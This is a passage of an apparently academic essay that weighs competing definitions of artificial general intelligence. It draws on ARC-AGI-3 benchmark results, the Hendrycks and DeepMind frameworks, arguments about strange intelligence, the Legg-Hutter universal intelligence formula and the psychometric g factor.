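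It is much harder to imagine someone who is intelligent but can't cope with anything new even for a moment. If she answered questions well but couldn't use a fact she had just heard, we would begin to suspect that she was only reciting. So there is a strong case that general intelligence includes coping with novelty, while lasting memory and great speed seem to be things that usually go with it. Efficiency also comes in degrees, and a definition that required human efficiency would exclude an alien that learned everything we can but needed twice as many examples.

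### Games without instructions

Chollet introduced a set of puzzles with his definition, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since published harder versions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the latest, a collection of 135 small video games, most of which the foundation keeps private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or select a square, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then carry out a plan.

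Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. So "humans solve 100%" doesn't mean that each person solved every game.

To score a level, the number of actions the human took is divided by the number the machine took, and the result is squared. The human figure comes from a player at or just below the middle of those who completed the level, such as the third best of four or five. If that player needs 10 actions, a machine that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a machine that matched the human on the first level and completed no others would score about 6.7%.

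| Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Official test at release, March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Official test | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Official test | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness, September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness, September 2026 | 99.9% |

The second and third scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and those for Astra from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out,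 the headline comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% used scores from different harnesses. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far higher.

Memory made a large difference even before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history had tripled Sol's scores. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Similarly, if Molaison played the same game with and without a notebook, he would reason equally well both times but score higher with the notebook. Human testers could use their ordinary memories, so there is a case for letting a model use its own.

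These results weakened the Comment's claim at the time. In February 2026 Chen and colleagues said that the leading models already had general intelligence, but a month later the best score on simple but unfamiliar games was 0.5%. The games were meant to test coping with novelty rather than a special talent, and the models failed nearly all of them. This weakens the possible reply that nobody has to be good at everything and that many intelligent people are bad at video games. By September the earlier scores were a much weaker objection to the claim. According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules.

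Even so, The Next Web quotes ARC Prize as "not claiming that it is AGI", and ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop as saying that evidence for calling it AGI is still lacking. Failing a test can be informative even if passing it isn't conclusive, so ARC Prize hasn't necessarily changed its standard. For example, failing an eye test is a good reason to stop someone driving, but passing it doesn't show that they can drive. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, warns that Chollet's approach may be too narrow, in which case the benchmark would measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

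The games also test only part of what setting a goal involves. *ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities it measures, because the player has to discover what counts as winning. But the instructions given to every model include the sentence "Your goal is to win." The model therefore doesn't have to decide whether the game is worth playing. That is consistent with Chollet's definition, which doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes.

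A high score also doesn't show that a system is efficient in every sense. The test counts moves but ignores how much the model thinks between them. Astra's 62.7% cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $470 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers around $20 for each game they solved. More importantly, the test doesn't account for what a model learned beforehand. The foundation believes that developers' models had trained, by accident or on purpose, on many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code. The foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones to prevent such training.

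A large enough lookup table would get full marks on ARC-AGI-3, because a game of limited length has only finitely many possible sequences of coloured grids. The table would still get no credit under Chollet's definition, which, unlike the score, takes account of what a system started with. To apply his definition to Astra, we would need to know how much of its success at new games came from training and how much it worked out while playing.

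## Do stricter definitions exclude people as well as machines?

Requiring goals, a body or learning would add a new kind of condition to the definition. A critic could instead keep breadth and depth as the conditions but require a system to do more things, or do them better, before it counts as generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues reply that if we raise the standard much further, people fail it too. This is also their main argument for a broad definition.

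### Who is "a human"?

The informal definition of AGI refers to tasks "that a human can do", and Chen and colleagues consider three things "a human" might mean. It might mean the best expert at each task. Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry but wasn't an expert in number theory, so on this reading she would lack general intelligence. It might mean an imaginary person with every skill that any human has, in which case Albert Einstein would fail because he couldn't speak Mandarin. Or it might mean one individual, with a mixture of strengths and gaps. Chen and colleagues argue that only this last reading describes something humans actually have.

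An online essay, *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, explains how easily people slip into the stricter readings. A machine that could do "anything a human can do on a computer" would have to be a genius in every field if the phrase covers anything that *any* human can do, since some humans are geniuses, though the standard sounds ordinary. *The Relativity of AGI* considers an even stricter requirement, that a system be able to solve any problem at all. Such a system would have to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program will ever stop, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do that.

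The argument works against anyone who offers one of these standards as a definition of what Einstein had. But a definition that excludes every individual isn't always mistaken. A general hospital can treat almost any illness, and the definition of a general hospital isn't wrong because no single doctor can do the same. Someone might similarly want the term "AGI" for a machine that could do the work of a whole staff. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd gives a reason to use it this way. A system that can do almost everything people do could act as an independent worker and speed up science, whereas one with large gaps remains a tool. If we want to predict when AI will have those effects, it doesn't matter whether Einstein would qualify.

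So the argument supports the Comment's reading, because the Comment is about a property that individual people have. It doesn't show that everyone who uses "AGI" to mean something more demanding is confused.

### What a typical adult could learn

The three readings also leave out at least one reasonable possibility. A commenter on the same essay suggested that AGI should be able to do every computer task as well as a median human with a month's training in it. He pointed out that most people don't know the rules of chess, but we would expect AGI to play at roughly the level of a keen beginner. The essay's author accepted a version of this, provided the machine could have the training too.

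Einstein meets this standard because he could have learned Mandarin. But the standard could require either the ability to learn any one task or the possession of every skill at once. Suppose there are 500 tasks, and a typical adult could learn any one of them in a month. She couldn't learn them all, because that would take almost 42 years and she would have forgotten the early ones by the end. Requiring a machine to have all 500 skills at once would therefore hold it to a standard that no person meets. The fair version gives the person and the machine a month to learn a task that neither knows, then compares their results.

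This tests learning, so it is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. It is stricter than the Comment's definition in one respect, because a machine could have great breadth and depth without learning anything further. Yet it doesn't exclude ordinary people. The hard part is deciding what a month's training means for an LLM. If engineers spend the month retraining the model, they deserve some of the credit. The comparison is much fairer if the model only reads the manual that a trainee would read.

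### How quickly thresholds exclude people

A definition that requires passing many tests can exclude most people, even if each test is easy. Suppose it lists 20 tests and 90% of adults pass each one. If the results are independent, about 12% of adults (0.9^20) pass all 20.

In reality, people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, which Scientific American describes as generally established. This concentrates the failures among fewer people, so more people pass every test. In the extreme case, the same 10% fail every test and the other 90% pass them all. The table shows how much difference this makes. The middle column assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that any two tests have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one.

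| Adults who pass each test | Pass all 20, correlation 0 | Pass all 20, correlation 0.5 | Pass all 20, correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million | 5% | 50% |
| 90% | 12% | 48% | 90% |
| 95% | 36% | 66% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99% |

If only one adult in ten fails each test, and results on different tests have a correlation of 0.5, the tests together still exclude about half of all adults. Chen and colleagues are therefore right that a long list of modest requirements can be a standard that few people meet.

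The obvious remedy is to require almost all of the tests, as the informal definition does. If 18 passes out of 20 are enough, the share of adults who qualify rises from 12% to 68%, even if results on different tests are uncorrelated. But a machine could then qualify while failing any two tests, including the two that critics care about most. Anyone who excuses Einstein for not knowing Mandarin but doesn't excuse an LLM for its poor memory has to explain why memory matters more.

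### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives the most detailed of the stricter definitions. It defines AGI as a machine whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test results correlate. They chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10% of the total, and divided them into narrower skills worth a few points each. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

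| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
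| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for memory storage are the most striking result. The tests ask, for example, whether a model can summarise the end of a novel that a user showed it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system without this ability has a kind of "amnesia" and must learn the context again in every conversation. Developers compensate by letting models read very long texts at once, and they add search tools to make up for inaccurate recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions"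 because they use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another.

Nobody knows what a well-educated adult would score, because the published results are only for machines. But the marking is strict enough to make 100% very unlikely. The full two points for science require top grades in at least two of the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American students take at school for college credit. Usually about a fifth of those who take such an exam do that well. Another two points are for calculus, which most adults never studied or have forgotten. Three points are for generating images and short videos, such as a video of somebody typing, which few people could make without a camera. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100% means mastery of everything they test, not just a college degree.

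Some clearly intelligent people would do much worse. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, and later graduated from Radcliffe College and wrote several books. She would have lost nearly all the points for visual and auditory processing, and more points on the parts of working memory that use pictures and sounds. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no lasting memories after his brain surgery, would have scored about 90% at best. His amnesia was a severe disability and he couldn't live by himself, but it would be strange to say that he no longer had general intelligence.

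GPT-5 lost 43 points, 23 of them for seeing, hearing and speed, including the parts of working memory that involve images and sound. These losses are like Keller's, so they are weak evidence that it lacked general intelligence. The other 20 were mostly for storing memories, recalling things accurately and solving unfamiliar problems. Failing to solve unfamiliar problems is much stronger evidence, since we'd doubt that a person who couldn't do that at all had general intelligence.

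The total also depends on how we add up the points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that anyone making a claim about AGI can control the weights and the rule for combining scores, but not the psychological theory. If we leave out vision, hearing and speed, GPT-5 gets 44 points out of 70, or 63%, which isn't very different from 57%. But Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. If we took that literally and gave each model the score of its weakest ability, both would get zero, and so would a person with complete amnesia.

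Even the number of abilities depends on the purpose. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the ten to two: reasoning about new situations and knowledge gained from experience. It does so to model mathematically how using AI might change human thinking.

There appear to be no published scores for 2026 models. Todd expected GPT-5.4, combined with software that lets it act as an agent, to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 suggests that on-the-spot reasoning has improved a great deal. Memory is harder to judge because Astra's best score depended on software that managed its memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues might well count as another contortion.

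### DeepMind's levels

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions and case studies, then proposed a series of levels rather than a single threshold. The levels compare a system's performance with people's and rate narrow and general systems separately. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of this scheme, in which the chess computer Deep Blue is a "virtuoso" but only a narrow one. For general systems, the levels cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

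| Level | Standard | Would an ordinary adult reach it over a wide range of tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Yes |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Probably not |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | No |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | No |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans | No |

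The word "skilled" makes a large difference. If the skilled adults are accountants for accounting and translators for translation, a "competent" system has to match a typical accountant at accounting and a typical translator at translation. That is again a composite person, though a less able one than an expert in everything. Todd defends the comparison on the grounds that employers don't hire people at random. That makes sense for judging whether a machine could do people's jobs, but it is a weak reason to deny a machine general intelligence, since the accountant can't translate either.

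Morris told Scientific American that people like the scheme because it is practical. It also shows how much of the dispute is about which level to call AGI. Morris and her colleagues rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" in 2023, so in one sense they had already made the claim that Chen and colleagues made three years later. Todd reports that a 2025 update still placed AI at the emerging level, not the competent one, and concludes that we don't have AGI yet. Someone who thinks AGI begins at the emerging level could accept the same rating and conclude that we do. People could also disagree about the rating itself, because the scheme doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many a system must do to count as general.

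DeepMind's researchers have since tried to fill some of these gaps. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The researchers would give machines and people the same private tests under the same conditions, and work out what percentage of people each machine beats on each faculty. They would compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and no longer with specialists.

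This is a clear improvement, because it would show how both people and machines perform. But their interpretation of the results is too strict. They say that a system below the human median on even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in eleven. So even on the more generous assumption, more than nine adults in ten would have significant cognitive weaknesses by this standard. That may be true, but then such weaknesses are compatible with general intelligence.

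Burnell and colleagues can't yet rank any real system in this way. They say good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They would also test a machine together with its built-in tools, because separating the model from the rest is becoming impractical. They admit that this awkwardly makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

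Both DeepMind frameworks and Hendrycks and colleagues' score judge a system by what it can do. Raising the threshold therefore excludes more people without excluding the lookup table, so none of them would resolve the objection of the critics who began this dispute.

### What the term originally meant

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus can reply that they aren't raising the threshold. In their view, the original standard of robust, flexible competence stayed broadly the same for many years, and Chen and colleagues replaced it with an easier one.

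The early uses of the term only partly support them. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud was the first to use it, in a 1997 paper. He described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. This standard is demanding, but it is mostly about whether a system can take over people's work. That makes it quite like the economic definitions of AGI that Quattrociocchi and his co-authors treat as a later departure.

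Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined the same term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel that appeared in 2007. Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve problems that the system had no knowledge of when it was made. This definition fits the complaint much better because it covers novelty, which breadth and depth don't, and requires a degree of autonomy, which Chen and colleagues reject as a requirement.

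The 2007 definition also weakens Chen and colleagues' main argument. It is stricter than theirs, but almost every adult meets it because it requires certain kinds of ability and only a reasonable amount of each. A plumber can learn to solve new problems, as Curie could. A definition can therefore exclude an LLM without excluding people, as long as the abilities it adds are ones that people generally have.

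Marcus has proposed a standard of this kind himself. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes his 2022 definition, which requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He also proposed a test that requires a single system to succeed at three of five tasks, one of them based on making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Most adults can make coffee. But this test is a list of tasks with a pass mark, and in 2026 he and his co-authors say that even success on many tasks isn't enough. They could answer that a strange kitchen tests flexibility in a way a written exam doesn't.

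They also cite a recent paper by Hendrycks and colleagues as reaffirming the old standard. Marcus is one of those colleagues, so this support is less independent than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues do insist on accurate recall and warn against models trained on the test questions. But they define AGI by a set of test scores, which is not what one would expect from people who think test scores miss the point.

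### Raising the bar and lowering it

Many AI researchers make the opposite complaint, that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. A Scientific American article makes the same complaint in its title, *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The article also reports that some of Microsoft's legal rights depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, so the two companies have agreed that a panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has.

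People have both lowered and raised the standard for machine intelligence. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could grease a car and have a fight as well as read Shakespeare. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling with them. Dropping those tasks lowered the standard, but people also appear to have raised it when they stopped treating chess, and later the Turing test, as good signs of intelligence in a machine after machines succeeded at them.

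A commenter on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* suggested a good explanation. People had assumed that any system that could do as many things as ChatGPT could also do everything else people do on computers, and they were wrong. Abilities go together in people, so a few of them are a good guide to the others. A person who can analyse a differential equation can nearly always copy a reference correctly, but early LLMs could often do the first and not the second.

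Suppose a school admits pupils on the basis of a spelling test, because good spellers have usually been good writers. When everyone gets a spellchecker, the school drops the test, but it still wants good writers. Critics of AI can likewise say that they stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence without changing what they mean by intelligence. But they should also say in advance what would convince them, or no result could ever count against their view. Marcus deserves some credit for doing this in 2022.

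The same commenters disagreed about which meaning of AGI to keep. The essay's author wanted ordinary people to count as general intelligences and proposed calling a system that matches the best humans at everything a weak superintelligence. Another reader answered that a definition is bad if it *includes* most humans. He said people had used "AGI" for fifteen years to mean something powerful enough to be dangerous, and that today's systems are not that powerful. He may be right about how people used the word, but this has little to do with whether machines have the general intelligence of an ordinary person.

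### Which of the critics' claims have dated

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also made claims early in 2026 about what models couldn't do. These claims matter because the old standard supports their argument only if machines still fail to meet that standard.

| Claim in early 2026 | How it stands in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models don't generalise reliably to new situations | Much weaker for one kind of novelty: on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, the best score on ARC Prize's own test rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September |
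| Models struggle with reasoning over long tasks | Partly overtaken: agents now work for much longer without supervision |
| Models rely on people to set, check and correct their tasks | Partly overtaken: some agents don't need a request for each action, but people still give them their instructions |
| Models lack persistent goals | Still arguable: an agent can keep working on a goal, but usually one that somebody gave it |
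| Proofs of open problems are isolated and recombine known techniques | "Isolated" has dated, because models have since produced many more; whether the techniques are new has to be judged case by case |
| Models are brittle and sensitive to how a question is put | Not settled by these results |

Their evidence for brittleness includes a 2025 study of medical models. The models stayed accurate when important information was missing from the question, which suggests they weren't relying on it. They also became unstable after small changes. These are serious faults, but the study tested earlier models, so someone would have to repeat it with current ones. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also depended heavily on the connecting software, which shows some sensitivity to its surroundings.

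Todd's list of weaknesses is also partly outdated. He wrote that nearly everyone was better than the leading models at running a project for longer than about two days, at visual navigation and at dealing with people who were trying to cheat them, and that the models couldn't match children at Pokémon. Astra's performance on unfamiliar video games makes the Pokémon example much less persuasive, but it doesn't show whether a model could organise a contractor to decorate a bathroom, another of his examples.

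These changes strengthen Chen and colleagues' position even on the 2007 definition. Learning to play games it had never seen is a fair example of a system solving problems that were unknown to it when it was built. The requirement for autonomous self-control is harder to meet, and the critics can still insist on it without excluding any healthy adult.

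## Is general intelligence one thing that a definition could capture?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, reject what they call the linear model, on which every intelligent being has a place on a line from less to more intelligent. On this model, AI progresses from narrow systems such as chess computers to human-level AGI, and then to superintelligence. Anyone who wants to raise or lower the standard for general intelligence assumes that there is such a line. If there isn't, Chen and colleagues and many of their critics share a false assumption.

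### What is wrong with "human-level"?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "human-level intelligence" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people stop treating achievements such as mastery of chess as signs of human-level intelligence once machines manage them, though they may only be recognizing that those achievements were bad tests.

The vagueness is more serious than with a word like "bald". Baldness depends mostly on the amount of hair, whereas general intelligence depends on many quantities, and there is no agreed rate at which a gain in one makes up for a loss in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine somebody who lists every type of mental task, gives each a weight, and combines a system's results into a single score. The system might get 3.56 on this scoring model, but another that is about equally plausible would give it a very different score.

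Critics call the human standard unprincipled because it treats one species' talents as the measure of intelligence. People learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic, can hold very little in mind at once, and soon forget what they don't practise. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite "being bad at spelling". It would be unfair for a dolphin to judge our intelligence by our echolocation, and just as unfair for us to conclude that a language model lacks general intelligence because its computer doesn't work in a desert without power.

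Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as "the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information". Intelligence is more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. Because there are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort and weigh them, they conclude that intelligence has a huge number of dimensions and that any single score loses most of the information.

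Some comparisons are still possible. If one system does at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, it ranks at least as high under any choice of weights. Even when each is better at something, nearly every sensible choice of weights may give the same ranking. A pocket calculator beats a person at arithmetic but loses at almost everything else, so only somebody who cared about little except arithmetic would rank it higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess computers are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", so their argument doesn't undermine the clear cases in the Comment. The comparison between people and LLMs is much less secure, because each is far better than the other at many things and the ranking therefore depends on the weights.

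### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence *familiar* to the extent that it resembles ours and *strange* to the extent that it doesn't. It can be familiar outwardly, in what it does, or inwardly, in how it does it. For example, Claude gives an outwardly familiar answer to 36 plus 59, but its method of adding is at least partly strange. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman skill in some areas, poor performance in others, and occasional mistakes that almost no human would make.

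Their main example is image-recognition programs. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gives it an absurd label. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that programs make these mistakes because they use real information about objects that people can't see, whereas many critics have taken the mistakes to show that the programs never learned what the objects were. Ilyas's team altered pictures so that a program would mislabel them, for example taking a dog for a cat, and then trained a new program on those pictures with the wrong labels. The new program correctly recognised many unaltered pictures, so the alterations must have contained real information about what cats look like.

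Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude from this view of intelligence that sceptics about AGI can't use a bizarre failure on one or a few tasks to show that a system lacks general intelligence. They point out that optical illusions fool people, yet we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence. They also conclude that enthusiasts can't use a high score on one kind of test to show that a system has broad abilities. LLMs can beat the average person on IQ tests, but such scores may predict other abilities only in people.

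Both conclusions seem right for the same reason. If a colleague confused a strawberry with a toy poodle, we would worry about her mind in general, because people who make that mistake usually have other problems too. We can't infer the same about a machine whose abilities don't occur together the way they usually do in humans.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are talking about isolated errors, though, and a large set of related failures can still show that a system lacks a capacity. For example, the leading models' failure at nearly all the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 was too widespread to compare to an optical illusion. Similarly, success at many unrelated tasks is much better evidence of a model's breadth than a high score on an IQ test.

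### A tangle of abilities

The philosopher P. D. Magnus reached a similar view of the Comment in *Turing cycles*. He thinks its arguments are wrong in some details, but that its question is the bigger problem. He describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", tangled together, so AI may have it in one sense but not in another. The history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one sort of thing.

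Kenny Easwaran, writing on Daily Nous, suggested that the idea of a single general intelligence may have come from Turing's work on computation. Turing showed that there can be a universal computing machine, which produces the same output as any other computing machine when given that machine's description and input. In this sense, an old laptop with enough time and memory can compute anything that the newest supercomputer can. Computation is therefore completely general in a precise way, and Easwaran thinks that people have illegitimately mixed this idea with whatever kind of intelligence humans have.

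He doubts that Turing would have argued the same way. A universal machine usually runs much more slowly than the machine it copies, and acting intelligently often depends on acting in time. A driver who works out how to avoid a lorry only after the crash hasn't driven intelligently. The description we give the universal machine may also contain all the cleverness, in which case the machine itself contributes very little.

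Easwaran still thinks that people are more general than thermostats, calculators and probably many animals. But he thinks that governments, corporations, Wikipedia, some other animals and now some neural networks are too different from us to rank as more or less general. He says they have "different ranges of generality". The philosopher Cameron Buckner agrees, and expects us to share the world with agents that are more general than us in some ways and much less general in others.

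The complaint about universality doesn't directly undermine the Comment, since Chen and colleagues deny that general intelligence requires the ability to do everything. The point about different ranges is a bigger problem for them. They say LLMs have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do, which sounds like a claim that both have the same property. If people and LLMs have different ranges of ability, we also need to know which range "general" refers to.

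### A formula that scores everything

Easwaran thinks the best case for a universal kind of intelligence is the one Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common and arrived at this definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed it mathematically.

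In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but a designer can set it almost any task by choosing what earns a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

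The agent's score is:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described by how it would act after any possible history of observations, rewards and actions |
| μ | An environment, described by how it would respond to the agent |
| E | All environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
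| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence (the symbol is the Greek letter upsilon) |

The environments need weights because there are infinitely many of them, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but we think it more intelligent to bet on the simple pattern.

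A simplified example with three environments shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the shortest programs that describe them are one, two and three bits long, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. (Real programs are much longer.) A specialist gets full marks in the simplest environment and nothing in the others, while an all-rounder gets half marks in all three.

| | Specialist | All-rounder |
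|---|---|---|
| Score in each environment | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| With weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.4375 |
| With equal weights of one third | 0.333 | 0.5 |

The specialist scores higher with Legg and Hutter's weights, but the all-rounder scores higher if all three environments count equally, even though neither agent has changed. In the full measure, a specialist in one complicated task, such as Legg and Hutter's example of Deep Blue, scores very low because that task has a tiny weight.

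Even if Occam's razor rules out equal weights, it doesn't settle which weights to use, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, more exactly, on the *reference machine* that runs the programs. Suppose that another machine needs two bits for the first environment and one for the second. The weights become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125, the specialist gets 0.25, and the all-rounder still gets 0.4375. A difference of one bit has reversed their order. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the machine can change which agent ranks higher. They expect the effect to be small for very capable agents if the machines are simple, but say that nobody has found an elegant solution.

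Easwaran objects that a universal intelligence in this sense is implausible unless one set of weights is objectively correct. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also accepts judging intelligence by performance in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Even with the weights fixed, the formula doesn't set a score at which general intelligence begins. It gives every agent a number, including one that acts at random. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the greatest expected reward and that no computer could run. Nobody knows the human score, which would be an obvious threshold. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans might score fairly low compared with some learning programs, since much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses. No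 program can calculate the measure exactly, either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains that it is only "asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to build a practical test from it.

The formula also doesn't exclude the lookup table. Legg and Hutter describe an agent only by what it would do after each possible history and put no limits on how it works inside, so a table whose responses always matched a person's would get the same score as that person. They do say that a library's contents are only data unless something can use them, but a table that gives the right answer every time does use its contents. So the most precise definition of general intelligence available is at least as broad as the Comment's.

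### The g factor

Psychologists start from test results instead, so nobody has to choose the weights in advance. People's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, and in 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single factor, *g* for general intelligence, explains this.

One common way to find g is to take the weighted average of the test scores that captures the most variation between people, which statisticians call the first principal component. It typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the total variation. Different sets of tests give very similar versions of it, and it helps predict how people do in education and at work.

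It is less clear what g is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity in the mind that would explain the pattern. The first could exist without the second, just as a cost-of-living index summarises thousands of prices without causing them. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, argued that each test draws on many small abilities, and scores correlate because the tests share some of those abilities. If he was right, the pattern doesn't come from a single general ability.

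g describes differences between people. If everybody had exactly the same mental abilities, there would be no differences for g to summarise, but people would still have general intelligence. The essay *general intelligence* compares g to a "Fly-Q" that predicts how well individual pigeons fly. Somebody trying to build the first aeroplane would do better to ask how birds stay up at all. The essay accepts that g is some evidence for general intelligence, because without general intelligence there probably wouldn't be IQ.

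Biologists have had a similar dispute over other animals. Responding to research on various species, Scott-Phillips and Barton called general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Another commentary, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (2017), states the same view in its title.

### A general factor in AI models

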